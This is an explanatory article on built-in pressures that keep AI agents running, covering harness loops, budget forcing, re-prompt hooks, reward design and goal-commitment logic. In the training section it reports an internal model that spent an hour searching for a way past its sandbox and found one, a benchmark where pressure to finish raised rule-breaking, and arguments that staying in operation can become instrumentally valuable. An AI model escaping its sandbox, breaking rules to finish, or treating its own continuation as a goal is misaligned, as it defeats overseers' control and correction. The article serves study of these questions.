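# Built-in pressure not to stop and goal-directed persistence in AI agents

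## What does it mean for an AI system to be under pressure not to stop?

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task by taking actions, such as running code, searching the web or sending messages, and that chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Most of today's agents are built around a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more text. Such an agent can run for seconds or for days, and something has to end the run. A pressure not to stop is any built-in feature that makes a system more likely to continue, regardless of what continuing achieves. The feature may be in the model's training, its instructions, or the ordinary software around it.

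An agent may keep going because it has a goal it has not reached yet, because it values running for its own sake, or just because it has a poor way of stopping. People who worry about AI systems resisting human control usually have the first two explanations in mind, while engineers who run agents mostly encounter the third, so it helps to begin with how agents stop.

### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only produces text. It takes in a prompt, split into short units called tokens, and adds new tokens one after another until something ends the output. To build an agent, developers add a harness, the software that gives the model tools, feeds back results and controls whether the model is called again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, the standing instructions and a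 list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can include hundreds of tool calls for a single user request, and it ends when the model returns a message with no tool call and the harness hands control back to the user.

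Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a small example in its documentation. A user asks the model to fix some failing tests. On its first turn, the model calls a tool that runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the program file and the test file. On the third, it edits the program and reruns the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in one sentence without calling a tool, and the loop ends.

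In that example, the model stopped producing text at least four times, but the run stopped only once. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for programmers, lists the reasons a single output can end: the model reached a natural stopping point, called a tool, declined the request, hit a limit on output length, or filled its context window (the most text it can handle at once). The harness determines what happens next. In the guide's sample loop, the harness queries the model again after a tool call and ends the loop in every other case, so the run ends whether the answer was finished or cut off at the length limit.

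The stop action is the output or move by which a system ends its own run. For Codex and Claude it is a reply without a tool call, but other designs exist. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined where 17 software kits for building agents get their signal to continue or stop. Thirteen rely on something the model generates, such as a fixed phrase, a reply without a tool call, or a call to a special "finish" tool. Three compute the decision in their own code, and the documentation for the last one was unclear. The researchers chose the kits for coverage rather than at random, so 13 out of 17 is not a rate for the whole field. In this common type of design, a run ends when the model produces a certain kind of output, and nothing guarantees that the output matches the state of the task. In one of their test runs, the task required a connection speed of at least 200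 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model called its "done" tool and the run ended.

GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot coding agent, keeps the two things apart. One signal means that the loop has ended, and the harness always sends it. Another means that the model considers the task complete, and it appears only if the model produces it. (In the agent's unattended mode, a missing completion signal triggers a re-prompt, an automatic message that sends the model back to work.)

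### Three ways for a run to end

The agent may stop itself, its budget may run out, or someone may stop it. Here "the agent" means the model and the harness together, as in *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). The agent therefore also counts as stopping itself when the harness ends the run because it has met a programmer's condition for completing the task.

An agent may stop itself before it has finished its task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), or to clarify a vague request (13%). These percentages are rough because Claude itself classified the reasons. Still, many of the stops were to ask the user something, which an agent that never stopped itself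 could not do.

A budget is a cap on turns, time, money or tokens. In the test-fixing example, a cap of two turns would have ended the run before the edit. Anthropic's harness reports such an ending as an error rather than a success, and Anthropic notes in a code sample that the model may have been wrapping up or in the middle of a tool call when it hit the limit. Wang and colleagues call a hard cap a backstop and warn against treating it as evidence of completion. Designers often combine a cap with other ways to end a run. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the loop can end when the agent calls a completion tool, replies in plain text with no error pending, fails three times in a row to recover from an error, or reaches an iteration limit.

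Users also affect how long an agent runs. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users around 9%, where a turn is the period from when the agent starts work to when it stops. The most common reason is to supply missing information or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happen because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that users' growing trust, harder tasks and product changes all contributed. A long run is therefore weak evidence about what the model itself is like.

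Sometimes an agent reaches none of the three endings when it should. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that scans agents' source code for loops that can repeat resource-intensive steps with no effective limit. It scanned 6,549 public code repositories and flagged 74 loops, of which the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. One project contained a loop that queried the model again as long as its replies included a request for a web search. The loop added every exchange to a growing history and had no cap on rounds or time, so only the model's own output could end it. Because the tool finds only faults visible in the code, it misses agents that repeat themselves inside a well-formed program. The 68 cases therefore show that the failure exists in real projects, but not how common it is. A milder form can occur without faulty code. *AgentLoop*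 (2026), a paper on runtime control, notes that an agent may continue after further searching has stopped producing anything useful, using more computation for little new information. The paper proposes an extra control layer to address this.

### Persistence, memory and services that are always on

"Persistence" has several meanings in writing about agents. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against confusing the text of the current conversation, a memory of past episodes, a saved record of a task that the agent can resume, a learned skill, and a lasting permission to act. All of these can survive while the agent does nothing. A user of Claude's agent software can reopen yesterday's session with its full history, even though no agent ran overnight. An agent with no memory beyond its present run can still be extremely persistent within that run.

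An always-on service is a different case. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends on delivery, such as an answer or a tested patch, from responsibility that continues across later events. An agent assigned to watch a mailbox for urgent messages should still be running at three in the morning, and its running is not evidence that it is reluctant to stop.

Persistence here means persistence in a task. An agent shows goal-directed persistence when it keeps going, and changes its methods when blocked, because doing so serves a goal. It shows unbounded task persistence when it pursues a task and would never stop on its own. The mailbox agent may run for years without showing unbounded task persistence, if it would shut down quietly once its assignment expired.

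### Policies, goals and values

A policy is the rule, learned or written, that determines what a system does in each situation. A thermostat has a policy, and so does a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. A complete description of a policy doesn't need to mention what the system wants, if it wants anything.

A pressure not to stop can be expressed in numbers. Suppose an agent takes the stop action with the same probability *p* at every step, so its runs last 1/*p* steps on average. If a change to the model or the harness lowers *p* from 1/10 to 1/100, the average run grows from 10 steps to 100. This tenfold increase in persistence can be calculated without assuming that the agent has a goal.

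A goal is an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about. An agent values something terminally if it values it for its own sake, and instrumentally if it values it only because it helps to bring about something else. Someone who buys a train ticket to visit a friend values the ticket instrumentally, and no longer has a reason to want it if the friend cancels. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that staying in operation could acquire instrumental value for an AI system even where it is not a terminal goal, though whether this happens depends on the system and its constraints.

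### The agent that is still working after midnight

Suppose a company tells an agent in the afternoon to write a quarterly report and file it in an online archive. Just after midnight, someone looks at the log and finds the agent still making tool calls every few seconds. Why is it still running?

- A fixed pressure: something in the model, the prompt or the harness makes the stop action unlikely or undoes it. The content of the task plays no part. Perhaps the harness sends a re-prompt whenever the model falls silent, or training has left the model with a habit of always making one more check. On this account the agent might well have gone on in the same way if the report had been in the archive since nine o'clock.
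- A terminal value on running: the agent values being in operation for its own sake. The report is the occasion for running, or a means to it, and would matter to the agent only as far as it kept the run alive.
- A task goal: the agent is trying to get the report filed and, as far as it can tell, has not managed it. The archive may have rejected the format, or a figure may be missing. Running has instrumental value, and the agent carries on because stopping now would leave the report unfiled.

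The log as described fits all of these explanations, but they make claims about different parts of the system. A fixed pressure can be entirely in the harness, even if the model inside would have stopped hours ago, whereas a terminal value on running is part of how the agent selects its actions. More than one explanation can be true at once. An agent could be trying to file the report inside a harness that would not have let it stop anyway, and both facts would explain why it is still running.

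### Two senses of "drive"

Much of the argument over such cases depends on which of two senses of "drive" is meant. In one sense, a drive is a built-in push, like hunger. *Artificial Id* (2026) uses the word in roughly this sense, for an adaptive mechanism that is separable from general reasoning and can arise without a task-specific objective. The other sense goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whose paper "The Basic AI Drives" lists several drives, among them self-protection and acquiring resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes his description of them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Nobody builds these drives in. They are supposed to follow from having almost any goal, because continuing to operate helps a system achieve most goals. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) restates the idea as a hypothesis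 about sufficiently capable goal-directed systems, and argues that the key question is whether people can reliably suppress or amplify such behaviour, not whether an AI system can show it.

A common objection is that AI systems have no built-in push not to stop. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of people who disagree about AI risk, attributes this objection to five speakers on the optimistic side. They argue that because AI is designed by humans and not shaped by evolution, it lacks inherent drives such as self-preservation and has no motive to threaten anyone. This does not answer Omohundro's argument, which never assumed an inherited urge. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that some versions of the objection neglect the instrumental argument. He finds a better version in the point that evolution was not trying to produce creatures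 indifferent to power, and that developers who do try to in training might not find it so hard.

The opposite confusion also occurs. Some critics reply to Omohundro that an AI would have to care before it could have goals. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers that a drive can come from optimisation and the efficient pursuit of a goal, without human-like caring. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a conceptual preprint, mixes the two senses. It defines AI drives as "built-in optimization pressures" while defending the claim that AI systems are driven to pursue goals.

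If an engineer searches the midnight agent's model and harness and finds no built-in push to keep running, that rules out a fixed pressure, at least as far as the search went. The agent may still have a drive in Omohundro's sense, because its goal of filing the report would be enough to create one. If the harness re-prompts the model all night, the agent has a built-in drive, and its long run is not evidence for Omohundro's argument.

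## How is a pressure not to stop built into an AI system?

Developers can put a pressure not to stop into the program that picks a model's next token, into the prompt, or into the harness. They usually add it there on purpose, because their model keeps stopping before the work is done. Training can also produce this pressure, through a reward for every step or a reward for success alone, and it may then be a side effect of a choice made for another reason.

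### Blocking the end signal

A language model gives each possible next token a score. A decoding program converts the scores into probabilities and then picks one token. One of the possible tokens is a marker that ends the output or part of it. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, have such a marker between the working and the answer.

The decoding program can change that marker's score without changing anything else. Adding a number *b* to the score multiplies the odds of stopping at that point by *e* to the power *b*. A *b* of −2.3 cuts the odds to about a tenth of their original value, and a *b* of minus infinity rules the marker out.

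In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the absolute version, which they call budget forcing. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Then, whenever the trained model was about to output the marker that ends its working, their program blocked the marker and inserted the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

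On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, repeated blocking raised the score from 50% to 57%, which is only two more correct answers. The researchers also blocked the marker twice and compared the effects of inserting different words or none. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

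| What the program did | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Blocked twice, inserted nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Blocked twice, inserted "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Blocked twice, inserted "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Blocked twice, inserted "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Blocking alone made the model slightly worse on the two larger sets. The gains appeared only when the program also inserted a word, which seems to act as a very short prompt to reconsider. (The lead of "Wait" over "Hmm" is a single AIME problem, so not much hangs on the choice between them.)

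The gains flattened once the program had blocked the marker six times, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that blocking it too often can send the model into repetitive loops. When they drew samples until one came in under a set length, accuracy was higher for tight limits than for loose ones, so longer reasoning is not a good sign in itself. They suspect the model reasons briefly when its first approach is sound, and at length when it has gone wrong and has to backtrack.

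*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later tried to improve on the inserted word "Wait" by training a single new token to replace it. The new token outperformed "Wait" where "Wait" already helped, but brought no statistically significant benefit where "Wait" did not help. This suggests that a better token cannot help a model that gains nothing from thinking longer.

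Budget forcing can also have a set limit. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses two procedures. One keeps inserting "Wait" until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens, then lets the end-of-thinking marker through. In the other, the experimenters choose how many times to insert "Wait", and the only other cap is the model's limit of about 32,000 tokens.

All of this affects one stretch of reasoning. An agent whose decoding program makes it think longer can still end its run straight afterwards by replying without a tool call.

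### Telling the model to keep going

A developer can also make a model less likely to stop by telling it to keep going. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, from April 2025, recommends three reminders for every agent prompt. The one on persistence is an instruction to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" and to end the turn only when the model is sure that it has solved the problem. OpenAI says this is meant to keep the model from handing control back too early. The reminder works because the model was trained to follow instructions, and OpenAI says GPT-4.1 follows them more literally than its predecessors.

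OpenAI reports that the reminders raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair faults in open-source software, by close to 20%. That figure covers all three reminders together, not just the one about persistence. The other two are instructions to look things up with tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call. OpenAI gives a separate figure for explicit planning (4%) but none for persistence. It also does not say whether the 20% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points.

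The prompt behind OpenAI's best score on that test is much more forceful. It tells the model never to end its turn without having solved the problem, says the problem can be solved without the internet, and warns that hidden tests remain after the visible ones pass. This makes sense on a benchmark, where every problem is supposed to have a solution, but if a problem has none, the model can't end its turn without disobeying. The milder reminder has a different weakness because it makes stopping depend on the model being sure, and a model can be sure too early or never.

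A model can need such a reminder because it behaves as it would in a chat, where it is right to hand control back after each reply. OpenAI describes GPT-4.1 without the three reminders as "chatbot-like". Later models could also stop early, for other reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warns that on long agentic tasks GPT-5.1 "may end prematurely without reaching a complete solution". This model used far fewer tokens than GPT-5 on easy requests, and OpenAI found that it sometimes favoured brevity over completeness. OpenAI again addressed this with a prompt, which tells the model to carry changes through to implementation and checking unless the user pauses or redirects it.

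The wording has lasted through several generations of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* repeats the GPT-4.1 reminder almost word for word, under a heading about making the model more eager. The current guide, *Using GPT-6*, still suggests a prompt that tells the model to "persist until the user's intended goal is complete", except when a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. The reason for the instruction has changed, however. GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, stays coherent in long tasks better than earlier models, but it is more likely to stop and ask a question when the answer could change the result. Some of these stops are useful, so a prompt that removes them has a drawback.

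In the same guide, OpenAI also suggests telling GPT-6 Astra to repeat tests only after new changes, failures or unresolved concerns, because on small coding tasks the model tends to run broader tests than the change needs. So the same model can stop to ask a question too soon and also spend too long checking its work. A general instruction to persist might fix the first problem but make the second worse.

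### Sending the model back to work

A harness can leave the model's habits as they are and undo their effect. The model stops, and the harness starts it again.

The simplest form is a technique known as the Ralph loop. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering*, it goes back to the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley, who named it after the eager and naive Ralph Wiggum of *The Simpsons*. In its purest form it is one line of code:

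`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line reads a file of instructions, passes it to the coding agent, waits for the agent to exit and then repeats. The colon is a command that always succeeds, so the loop has no condition that could end it. On each run, the agent gets the same instructions but starts with the files as its last run left them. This lets the work progress, but it also means an agent can keep polishing a program it finished hours ago.

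Anthropic distributes a version of this as a plugin for Claude Code, described in its *Ralph Loop*. The plugin uses a stop hook, which is code that the harness runs whenever the model tries to end its turn. A stop hook can let the turn end, or it can block the ending and return a reason, such as the example in Anthropic's hook documentation that the test suite must pass first. The plugin's hook feeds the original prompt back in until the model prints an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or the loop reaches a set number of rounds.

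The agreed phrase is a weak check, because the model doing the work can print it whether or not the work is complete. Anthropic's newer `/goal` command gives the decision to a second model. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that the user types a condition, for example that all tests in a certain folder pass. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation so far and judges the condition "met", "not yet met", or "impossible". If the verdict is "not yet met", the main model starts another turn with the reason for that verdict as guidance. Otherwise, the harness clears the goal and stops re-prompting.

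The second model doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the main model has put into the conversation. A false report that the tests pass could therefore end the loop. A limit on turns has the same weakness if the user writes it into the condition, as in "or stop after 20 turns", because the second model also judges that from the conversation. Some of the harness's stops don't depend on any model's judgement of the task. The harness ends the loop when the main model goes several turns in a row without using a tool, and it clears the goal when the account runs out of credit. Anthropic has had to add such limits over time. If background work keeps a goal waiting while the session is idle, the harness now wakes the model at most three times before the user's next message. Earlier versions had no cap.

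If the harness sends the model back to work *n* times, this kind of pressure makes the average run *n* + 1 times as long. Suppose, as before, that the model takes its stop action with probability *p* at every step. Each stretch of work then lasts 1/*p* steps on average, and the whole run averages (*n* + 1)/*p* steps. With *p* at 1/10 and six re-prompts, the average run grows from 10 steps to 70, although the model is still just as likely to stop at each step.

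Real agents do not follow this formula closely. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 openly available models office tasks, with and without pressure to complete them. The pressure consisted of standing instructions in the harness, a sentence in the task telling the model not to stop until it was fully done, and up to six re-prompts. With pressure, the median number of tool calls per run roughly doubled, from 22 to 41, whereas the formula would give a sevenfold increase. This is probably partly because a model that has already stopped can answer a re-prompt with a short message and no further work. The pressure also raised the share of runs that broke a rule in an internal document, from 32.2% to 43.6%.

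### Paying for every step

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person assigns numerical rewards, and training makes the system more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Designers usually apply a discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.99 one step later and 0.99² two steps later.

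Suppose an agent receives +1 for every step it runs. If it runs forever, the total is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

If the designer now offers the agent a bonus of 50 for finishing the task, after which it receives nothing more, an agent that maximises its reward will decline, because 50 is less than the 100 it gets by continuing indefinitely. It will not take the bonus later either, because at every point in the run, waiting longer increases its total. If it runs for *n* more steps and then finishes, its total is 100 − 50 × 0.99ⁿ, which is 50 for finishing at once, 50.5 for finishing after one more step and about 82 after a hundred. The agent would choose to finish only if the bonus were above 100. With a discount of 0.999, the bonus would have to exceed 1,000, because the agent loses more by finishing when the designer gives more weight to future rewards.

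With a reward of −1 a step, the pressure is to stop. Running forever is worth −100, so an agent with no bonus in reach ends its run as soon as it can, even by failing. A bonus for finishing changes this only if it is close enough. With a bonus of 50 at the end, a task that takes 20 steps is worth about +23 to the agent, which is better than quitting for 0, but a task that takes 100 steps is worth about −45. Beyond about 40 steps, the agent does better to crash, give up or walk off a cliff, whichever is quickest.

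If all runs have the same length, adding the same amount to the reward at every step is harmless because it raises every policy's total equally. It matters when the agent can affect when the run ends.

Researchers have built this bias in by accident. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, a 2018 paper by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues, described a case in adversarial imitation learning. In this method, one network learns to imitate an expert while a second, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that a given move came from the expert. The imitator's reward rises with *D*. One common reward formula, −log(1 − *D*), is positive for every value of *D* between 0 and 1, while another, log *D*, is negative. When the imitation is so good that the discriminator can only guess, *D* is 0.5, and the first formula gives a reward of about +0.69 per step and the second about −0.69. Because the software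 counted everything after the end of a run as zero, agents trained with the first formula learned to avoid ending and those trained with the second learned to end early, whatever the expert had done. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed also learning a reward for the state after the end, so that ending would no longer count as zero by default.

Such a bias can go unnoticed. In a walking simulation that ends when the figure falls over, for example, a reward for keeping the run going looks just like a reward for walking well.

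### Paying only for success

A designer can reward only the outcome, not the individual steps. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure or quitting, with no penalty for effort. If the agent has a chance *q* of succeeding by going on, then going on is worth *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*. A probability cannot be negative, so going on is never worse than quitting. Discounting reduces the value of a distant success but cannot make it negative.

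This is a borderline case of a pressure not to stop, because the reward depends on what continuing achieves. But if effort isn't penalized, a one-in-a-million chance justifies another hour of work just as a one-in-two chance does. When success is impossible and the check is reliable, *q* is zero, so the reward gives the agent no reason either to continue or to stop. If the check can be fooled, *q* is above zero even for an impossible task.

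A small change to the rewards can make stopping the better choice. If one last attempt carried a penalty of 0.01, it would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 1%. If an honest report of failure earned 0.1, stopping would be better whenever the chance of success was below 10%.

Unlike the reward of +1 per step, this reward gives the agent nothing for continuing after it has succeeded. An agent that pursued it perfectly would finish a feasible task and have no reason to avoid finishing.

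*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) provides evidence from an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models ran into the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they work, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour looking for a way past the sandbox before it found one.

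This is good evidence that models differ in how soon they give up, and it suggests that training for long tasks can change this. It provides little evidence about outcome-only reward, because OpenAI does not describe how it rewarded the model. The comparison also doesn't separate persistence from ability, since a more capable model has more things left to try and may keep going longer even if it is just as inclined to quit.

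### A drive that can change its mind

The pressures described so far all push in one direction. In *Artificial Id* (September 2026), independent researcher Yakov Pyotr Shkolnikov proposed something more flexible. He observes that people still write most of an agent's retries and stopping rules by hand, and have to revise them when circumstances change. He would move part of this control into a separate, adaptive component inside the agent.

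Shkolnikov borrows the terms "ego" and "id" from psychoanalysis, but only to describe a division of labour. The ego is a general reasoning model, such as today's language models, that works out how to do things. The id holds the agent's current pursuits and gives each a priority. It can keep a pursuit going, lower its priority, stop it or favour another. The ego turns those priorities into plans and tool calls, and the results feed back into the id, which adapts and carries its state from one task to the next. The id may influence what the agent attempts, but a system outside both decides which actions go ahead.

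Nobody has tested this architecture as a whole. Shkolnikov tested one premise, that a useful drive can arise in something too simple to reason. He simulated a single-celled creature in a dish with a food source. In the worlds where it could use its sensors, its controller had twenty adjustable numbers. Each controller operated the body until an internal clock ran out, and the clock ticked twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the body. No controller received a reward or any information about its remaining time.

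In the first version of the dish, a rough guidance signal already brought the body close to the food. Selection then favored a constant backward push that held the body just inside the feeding zone without using the sensors. A steering controller that Shkolnikov built by hand did better, so selection had produced a solution that was easier to reach but worse. In the second version, he made the guidance out of date, and the controllers evolved to use the local food signal. The share of time spent near food rose from 3.4% to between 68% and 86%. In the third, he swapped the left and right food sensors partway through. A population that could still adapt learned the new arrangement, while a frozen population kept steering by the old arrangement and moved away from the food.

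The experiment supports the premise, within a very simple world. Controllers that last longer leave more copies, so the set-up closely resembles the ordinary reward of +1 a step, applied to the population instead of the individual. *Artificial Id* concedes that there is optimisation pressure at that level. The part of the proposal that matters most for stopping remains untested, because these controllers could only steer and had no stop action to choose.

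### What deserves the word "hardwired"?

People sometimes call all of these pressures hardwired, which suggests both that the system cannot get around them and that nobody can easily remove them, but often only one of these is true.

| Where the pressure is | Can the model still stop? | How a developer removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Not while the program blocks the marker | Change the decoding program |
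| Prompt | Yes, by disregarding the instruction | Delete the sentence |
| Harness | It can end a turn, but the harness starts another | Switch off the hook or loop |
| Training | Yes, but training has made it less likely | Train the model again |

Blocking the end marker is the most absolute of these methods while it is in place, because the model can't produce any output that gets around it. It is also among the easiest to undo, since the program can stop blocking the marker without changing the model. A re-prompt loop is also easy to undo. If the midnight agent is running only because of such a loop, its user can switch the loop off and leave the model as it is. "Hardwired" is a misleading word for a sentence in a prompt, because the model can disregard it and anyone with access can delete it.

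The term "built-in" fits a trained disposition better than it fits an instruction in a prompt or harness. The reward that produced the disposition is gone once training ends, but the disposition remains, spread across the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. A developer can't remove it by deleting a line, and it stays with the model in a new harness with a new prompt.

Even so, a trained disposition isn't permanent, and other inputs can outweigh it. GPT-5.1 came with a habit of ending early, but OpenAI found that a prompt could correct it. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI trained the model further to remember its instructions over long runs, and reports that its behaviour improved. A trained pressure may therefore be hard to remove completely but still fairly easy to counteract. The clearest case of hardwiring is probably the frozen controller in Shkolnikov's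 dish, which could not adjust when its sensors changed sides and kept steering away from the food.

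## When does an agent that pursues a goal give up?

A re-prompt loop keeps a system going even when there is nothing left to do. An agent that keeps going in order to reach a goal should behave differently, because the goal also gives it reasons to stop. Philosophers and computer scientists worked out those reasons in the 1980s and early 1990s while trying to explain what it means to intend something.

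### Why it can pay not to reconsider

Much of this work goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman argued that an intention is more than a combination of beliefs and desires, which is how most earlier theories treated it. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train wants to get to town and believes that the train will take her there, but she has also settled the question of how to travel and can plan around her decision. She stops comparing the train with the bus and starts working out when to leave the house.

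An agent with unlimited time to think would gain little from sticking to its plans, since it could work out the best action afresh at every moment. But people and computers take time to think, the world changes while they do, and nobody can build on a plan that might be different in a minute. Bratman accepted that an agent that leaves its plans alone will sometimes miss a better option. Leaving them alone can still serve the agent better in the long run than reopening every question.

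In Bratman's account, intentions have three roles. They give the agent problems to solve, so an agent that intends to file a report has to work out how. They rule out conflicting intentions, so an agent that intends to spend its last hour on the report can't also intend to spend that hour on something else. They also lead the agent to track whether its attempts succeed and to try another way if they fail. This last role is close to what goal-directed persistence means here.

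### The persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned this idea into logic by spelling out when an agent can drop a goal. Let *p* stand for "the report is in the archive". An agent *x* has *p* as a persistent goal if it wants *p* to become true later, believes that *p* isn't true yet, and won't drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. In symbols:

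`P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))`

GOAL means the agent has something as a goal, and BEL means the agent believes it. ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", □ means "always", and BEFORE(*a*, *b*) means *a* has to come before *b*.

The definition only lists what must happen before the agent drops the goal. The agent does drop it once this happens, because the theory also assumes that an agent's goals have to fit its beliefs. An agent that believes the report is already in the archive can't still have the goal of getting it there later.

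Cohen and Levesque call an agent fanatically committed if it gives up a goal only when it believes that the goal has been achieved or is impossible. Such an agent ignores every other reason to stop, so it still files a report after the user says that nobody needs it any more.

Their relativised version adds a condition *q*, the reason for having the goal, and lets the agent drop the goal when it believes *q* is false. If *q* is "the user wants this report filed", a cancellation is enough to end the work, provided the agent reads and believes it.

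Relativised goals also explain how an agent can change its methods without giving up. Suppose the agent converts the report to another format because it believes the archive will accept that format. If the archive rejects that format too, the agent no longer has a reason to convert the report, so it drops that smaller goal. It keeps the goal of filing the report and looks for another way to do it.

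### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, set out three strategies for keeping an intention. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) They picture the future as a tree whose branches are the choices open to the agent. Write φ for the outcome the agent intends, and "optional ◇φ" for the claim that at least one branch leads to φ. The strategies differ in how long the agent keeps its intention:

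- A blindly committed agent keeps it until BEL(φ), that is, until it believes it has succeeded.
- A single-minded agent keeps it until BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ), so it also stops when it no longer believes success is possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps it until BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ), so it also stops when the outcome is no longer among its goals.

The agent from the first section, still trying to file its report after midnight, would behave as follows under each strategy, assuming that it notices what has happened:

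| Strategy | The report is in the archive | Filing proves impossible | The user withdraws the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Single-minded | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Open-minded | Stops | Stops | Stops, if its goal depended on the request |

Rao and Georgeff allow an agent only goals that it believes it can achieve, so the open-minded agent stops when filing proves impossible. The last cell has an "if" because an open-minded agent follows its own goals, and withdrawing the request changes those goals only if the agent wanted the report filed because the user did. Cohen and Levesque's condition *q* makes that dependence explicit.

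In this logic, an agent can intend only what it believes to be achievable, so as long as the blind agent intends to file the report, it must keep believing that it can, even when it receives evidence that it can't. Rao and Georgeff also assume that every intention ends at some point, a rule they call "no infinite deferral". Under this rule, the blind agent will eventually believe it has filed the report, and if filing is impossible, that belief will be false.

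Rao and Georgeff match Cohen and Levesque's fanatical commitment to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true, but the two definitions treat doubt differently. After four failed uploads, an agent may have no idea whether the archive will ever accept the report. Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps trying because it doesn't believe that filing is impossible, while the single-minded agent gives up because it no longer believes that filing is possible. This difference matters in practice because a failed attempt often leaves an agent unsure.

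An agent can also mix strategies. Rao and Georgeff give the example of an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. It would drop the report if it no longer wanted it filed, but until then it would stick to its chosen method as long as it believed the method could work.

### How often should an agent check?

These definitions specify when an agent should give up, but not how often it should check whether to do so. Checking takes effort, as Bratman's argument implies, and researchers soon began to measure the trade-off in simulations.

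Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing The Tileworld*, described a simulated robot in a world that changes unpredictably while the robot acts. An experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world. They expected that the best strategy for deciding when to reason would depend largely on the environment.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 with a simpler version, in which holes appear and disappear on a grid and the agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. They compared cautious agents, which reconsidered their plans at every opportunity, with bold agents, which finished a whole plan before reconsidering, and measured how much of the available score each collected. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still good. They did worse than cautious agents when it changed fast,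 because they kept heading for holes that had disappeared and missed new ones nearby. What the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked also affected the results.

A small calculation shows why the speed of change matters so much. Suppose each check takes as long as *c* steps of work, and at every step there is a small chance *h* that the goal becomes pointless. An agent that checks every *k* steps spends *c*/*k* per step on checking. When its goal does become pointless, it works on for about *k*/2 steps before it notices, which costs about *hk*/2 per step on average. The sum of the two costs is lowest when

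*k* = √(2*c*/*h*).

If a check takes 2 steps and the goal becomes pointless once in 400 steps, the agent should check about every 40 steps. If the goal becomes pointless once in 25 steps, the agent should check about every 10. So when the goal becomes pointless sixteen times as often, the agent should check only four times as often.

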